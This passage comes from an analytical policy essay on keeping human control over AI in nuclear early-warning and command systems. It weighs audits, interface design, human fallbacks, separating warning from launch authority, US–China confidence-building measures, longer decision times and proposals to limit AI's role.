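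Kimball also wants independent audits. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican in July, calls on nuclear states to carry out "fail-safe reviews" of how someone might use AI to manipulate their forces. An audit report would be very useful to an attacker, so governments would want to keep it secret. Each major software update could also make the report out of date.

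A better display could help officers recognize when a system is falsely confident about something unfamiliar. In the earlier example, software responded to a conventional strike on a radar by reporting a 99% chance of nuclear attack. If the screen had also shown that such events were rare in all its simulations, the officer would have had a reason to doubt the figure. The display could also show which sensors were down and how old each record was. The evidence that such displays help is weak, since the redesigned one that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not make reviewers meaningfully more accurate. Officers also have little time to read caveats and may stop noticing any that appear on every alert.

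Officers need a way to work without the AI if it breaks down or they stop trusting it. Shaw and colleagues warn that people who overuse AI tools can lose the skills they need to work without them. The Arms Control Association wants the new American command system to have the same human oversight as the old one, without unnecessary software. A government that wanted a real fallback would have to maintain two ways of working and make officers practise the slower one. Exercises with the AI switched off would keep up their skills and show how much the AI was helping.

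### A person between the warning and the weapons

The Arms Control Association proposes separating early warning from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes this separation as physical, with no connection that would run from warning algorithms to launch authority.

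This human step would stop a software fault from reaching the missiles directly, but it would do much less about a false assessment that a person believed and passed on. The duty officer who alerted the bomber crews in June 1980 performed such a step, but his instructions left him little to decide. The step is more useful if the person is allowed to wait and has other information to check.

It also gives an enemy another link to cut. In the wargame about hacked nuclear forces, many vulnerable teams feared this and delegated or automated the launch. Kimball would add automatic "tripwires" that block any step towards nuclear use that a human hasn't approved. Governments want their weapons to work whenever a leader orders it and never otherwise. Each extra block helps prevent use without an order, but could also interfere when a leader does give one.

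Limiting the pace of approvals addresses a different failure, in which people approve so often that they stop thinking. In Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often halted with poorly explained errors, and operators had to press P to continue. They did this so many times a day that it became a habit, and one operator repeatedly restarted the machine during a real fault without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

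Officers who approve targets face a similar risk, though nuclear warning officers see far fewer serious alarms. A minimum time for each review might only make people wait until the time is up, so a limit on how many cases one person handles could work better. Commanders would then need more reviewers or have to attack fewer targets, and some targets would escape. Designers could help by building systems that send fewer questions to reviewers and give clearer explanations with each one. None of the laws and promises described earlier sets a numerical limit.

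### What rivals could agree

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* published an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their proposals:

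- Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare systems.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

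Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The proposals address the danger that software might attack a nuclear network without orders, leaving the victim minutes to work out whether the attack was deliberate. But Sisson's rule would still allow a person to order the attack, as most teams with the cyber weapon did in the wargame. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly would go further and prevent all cyber operations against nuclear command. That would deal with both dangers, but governments would give up an option they may value and could not easily tell whether their rivals had done the same.

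Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue talks on AI's risks. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand. They have no enforcement or verification.

A telephone call can help even without verification. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and the other government calls to say it was an accident. If that government would always make that call after an accident, but only half the time after a deliberate intrusion, the chance that it was deliberate falls to 43%. If it would call either way, the chance stays at 60%.

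The other side also has to answer calls in a crisis. Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An American leader who did not know this might mistake silence for guilt. If the two sides agreed in advance on a short holding message, such as that an incident is under investigation, the officer who picks up the telephone could respond more easily. Shaw and colleagues think governments should give crisis channels the same priority and investment as nuclear weapons, many of which cost far more.

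Advance notice of exercises and missile tests is also easy to give, and it provides context that sensors lack. The Soviet submarine launches of March 1980 would have looked less threatening if American officers had expected them. But the notice has to reach the people watching the sensors. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message apparently never reached the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

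Rivals could also agree on how their drones should behave near one another. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses confidence-building measures for military AI. One precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent incidents between their navies at sea. A version for autonomous systems might limit how close they could come to missile bases. The Arms Control Association proposes that any autonomous weapon switch itself off if it loses radio contact with its controllers. That would make an accidental strike on a missile launcher less likely, but an enemy could then disable the weapons by jamming their radios.

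Shared testing terms would help governments understand each other's claims. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has already produced three reports on terminology. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also calls for joint discussions of how to evaluate AI. Two governments could agree on what counts as a false alarm without revealing any software, but neither would know whether the other's system had passed its tests.

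Broader pledges would at least bring the information behind a decision into the discussion. According to Kimball, the United States told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, so the 2022 promise has survived a change of administration. Russia stated in its report to the same conference that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons. That statement covers more than the launch decision but is vaguer.

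It remains unclear what a person must do to meet such a pledge. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) suggests that future talks define the required degree of control and limit the type and extent of AI in nuclear systems. CNAS (2026) urged Trump to move discussions with China on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use and the safeguards around them. Outsiders could seldom check these reports, but a spy or defector could expose a detailed false statement more easily than a vague promise.

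### Taking away the deadline

Most of these remedies need time, which a government can gain by changing its forces and plans. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly calls for lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. Kimball proposes similar changes and also wants nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

Giving leaders more time has stronger evidence behind it than most of the other remedies. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, 20 minutes is enough to resolve almost every false alarm from one kind of sensor. If a leader can wait until the missiles should have landed, any false report of missiles in flight will be shown to be false, as Petrov's was, even if it came from a poisoned model or a fault that every reviewer had missed. Waiting would not settle a prediction that the other side was about to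 attack, because there is no arrival time to check it against.

If the attack is real, a government that waits might lose its silo-based missiles and its leaders. To retaliate, it would need submarines or other survivable forces, and communications that could still carry an order. These take years to build, and a small nuclear power may not be able to afford them. A sole-purpose pledge has a different drawback, because it would withdraw a threat that some allies rely on, that of nuclear use in response to a conventional invasion.

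The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says governments should use AI to give people longer to decide. It warns that they may instead rush to automate and respond faster, which could leave people less time.

### Can a required human make things worse?

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". Requiring human control can also make accidents more likely by giving people more to do under stress. The US Navy, for instance, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. In the flight manual, the Navy advises pilots to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

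This is a good reason not to require human control everywhere, but a weaker reason to remove people from nuclear warning. The navy knows from many thousands of aircraft launches how well the computer does, while nobody has comparable experience of nuclear attacks. Kahn wants armed forces to design systems, training and rules around the ways people rely on machines, and does not argue for giving up on human judgement.

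Dickerson goes further, arguing that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure", and that the illusion of oversight is worse than none. Whether it is worse depends on how others respond to having a reviewer. In the earlier example, a reviewer who shared the machine's fault in half of all false alarms still stopped 47.5% of them. But if engineers relied on that reviewer and let the software give twice as many false alarms, about 5% more would get through than with the original software and no reviewer. Engineers can avoid this by holding the software to the standard they would set if nobody checked its output.

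### Should AI stay out of nuclear warning?

The simplest way to stop AI from misleading warning officers would be to keep it out of their systems. The Arms Control Association comes close to this position when it calls reliance on AI in early warning "premature" for lack of real training data. But it does not propose a permanent ban, and Kimball's later proposal allows warning algorithms as long as nothing connects them to launch authority. He is stricter about targeting, and would forbid the use of AI-assisted software to choose targets for war plans or to suggest new ones during a nuclear war. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration calls for a treaty that would prohibit only the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear systems, but it doesn't define "reckless".

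Xiao and colleagues call a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic", and say both countries should consider its potential benefits. They propose breaking nuclear systems and crises into steps, identifying the risks at each, and then agreeing on red lines. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. Peters goes furthest, arguing that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be "irresponsible" not to use it.

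Nobody can yet show that AI meets Peters's condition in a nuclear crisis. But a ban on all AI would give up testable benefits, such as spotting a contradiction between two sensors. Such a ban would also be hard to define, and rivals would have little chance of verifying it.

Governments could adopt a narrower rule that lets AI organise data and flag reasons to doubt an alarm, but bars the riskiest use, which is counting its judgement as one of the independent confirmations that an alert requires. AI could then help officers catch a mistake, and they would still need separate evidence before treating an attack as real. It could also lead them to dismiss a true warning, so the rule suits a country whose forces could survive the delay.
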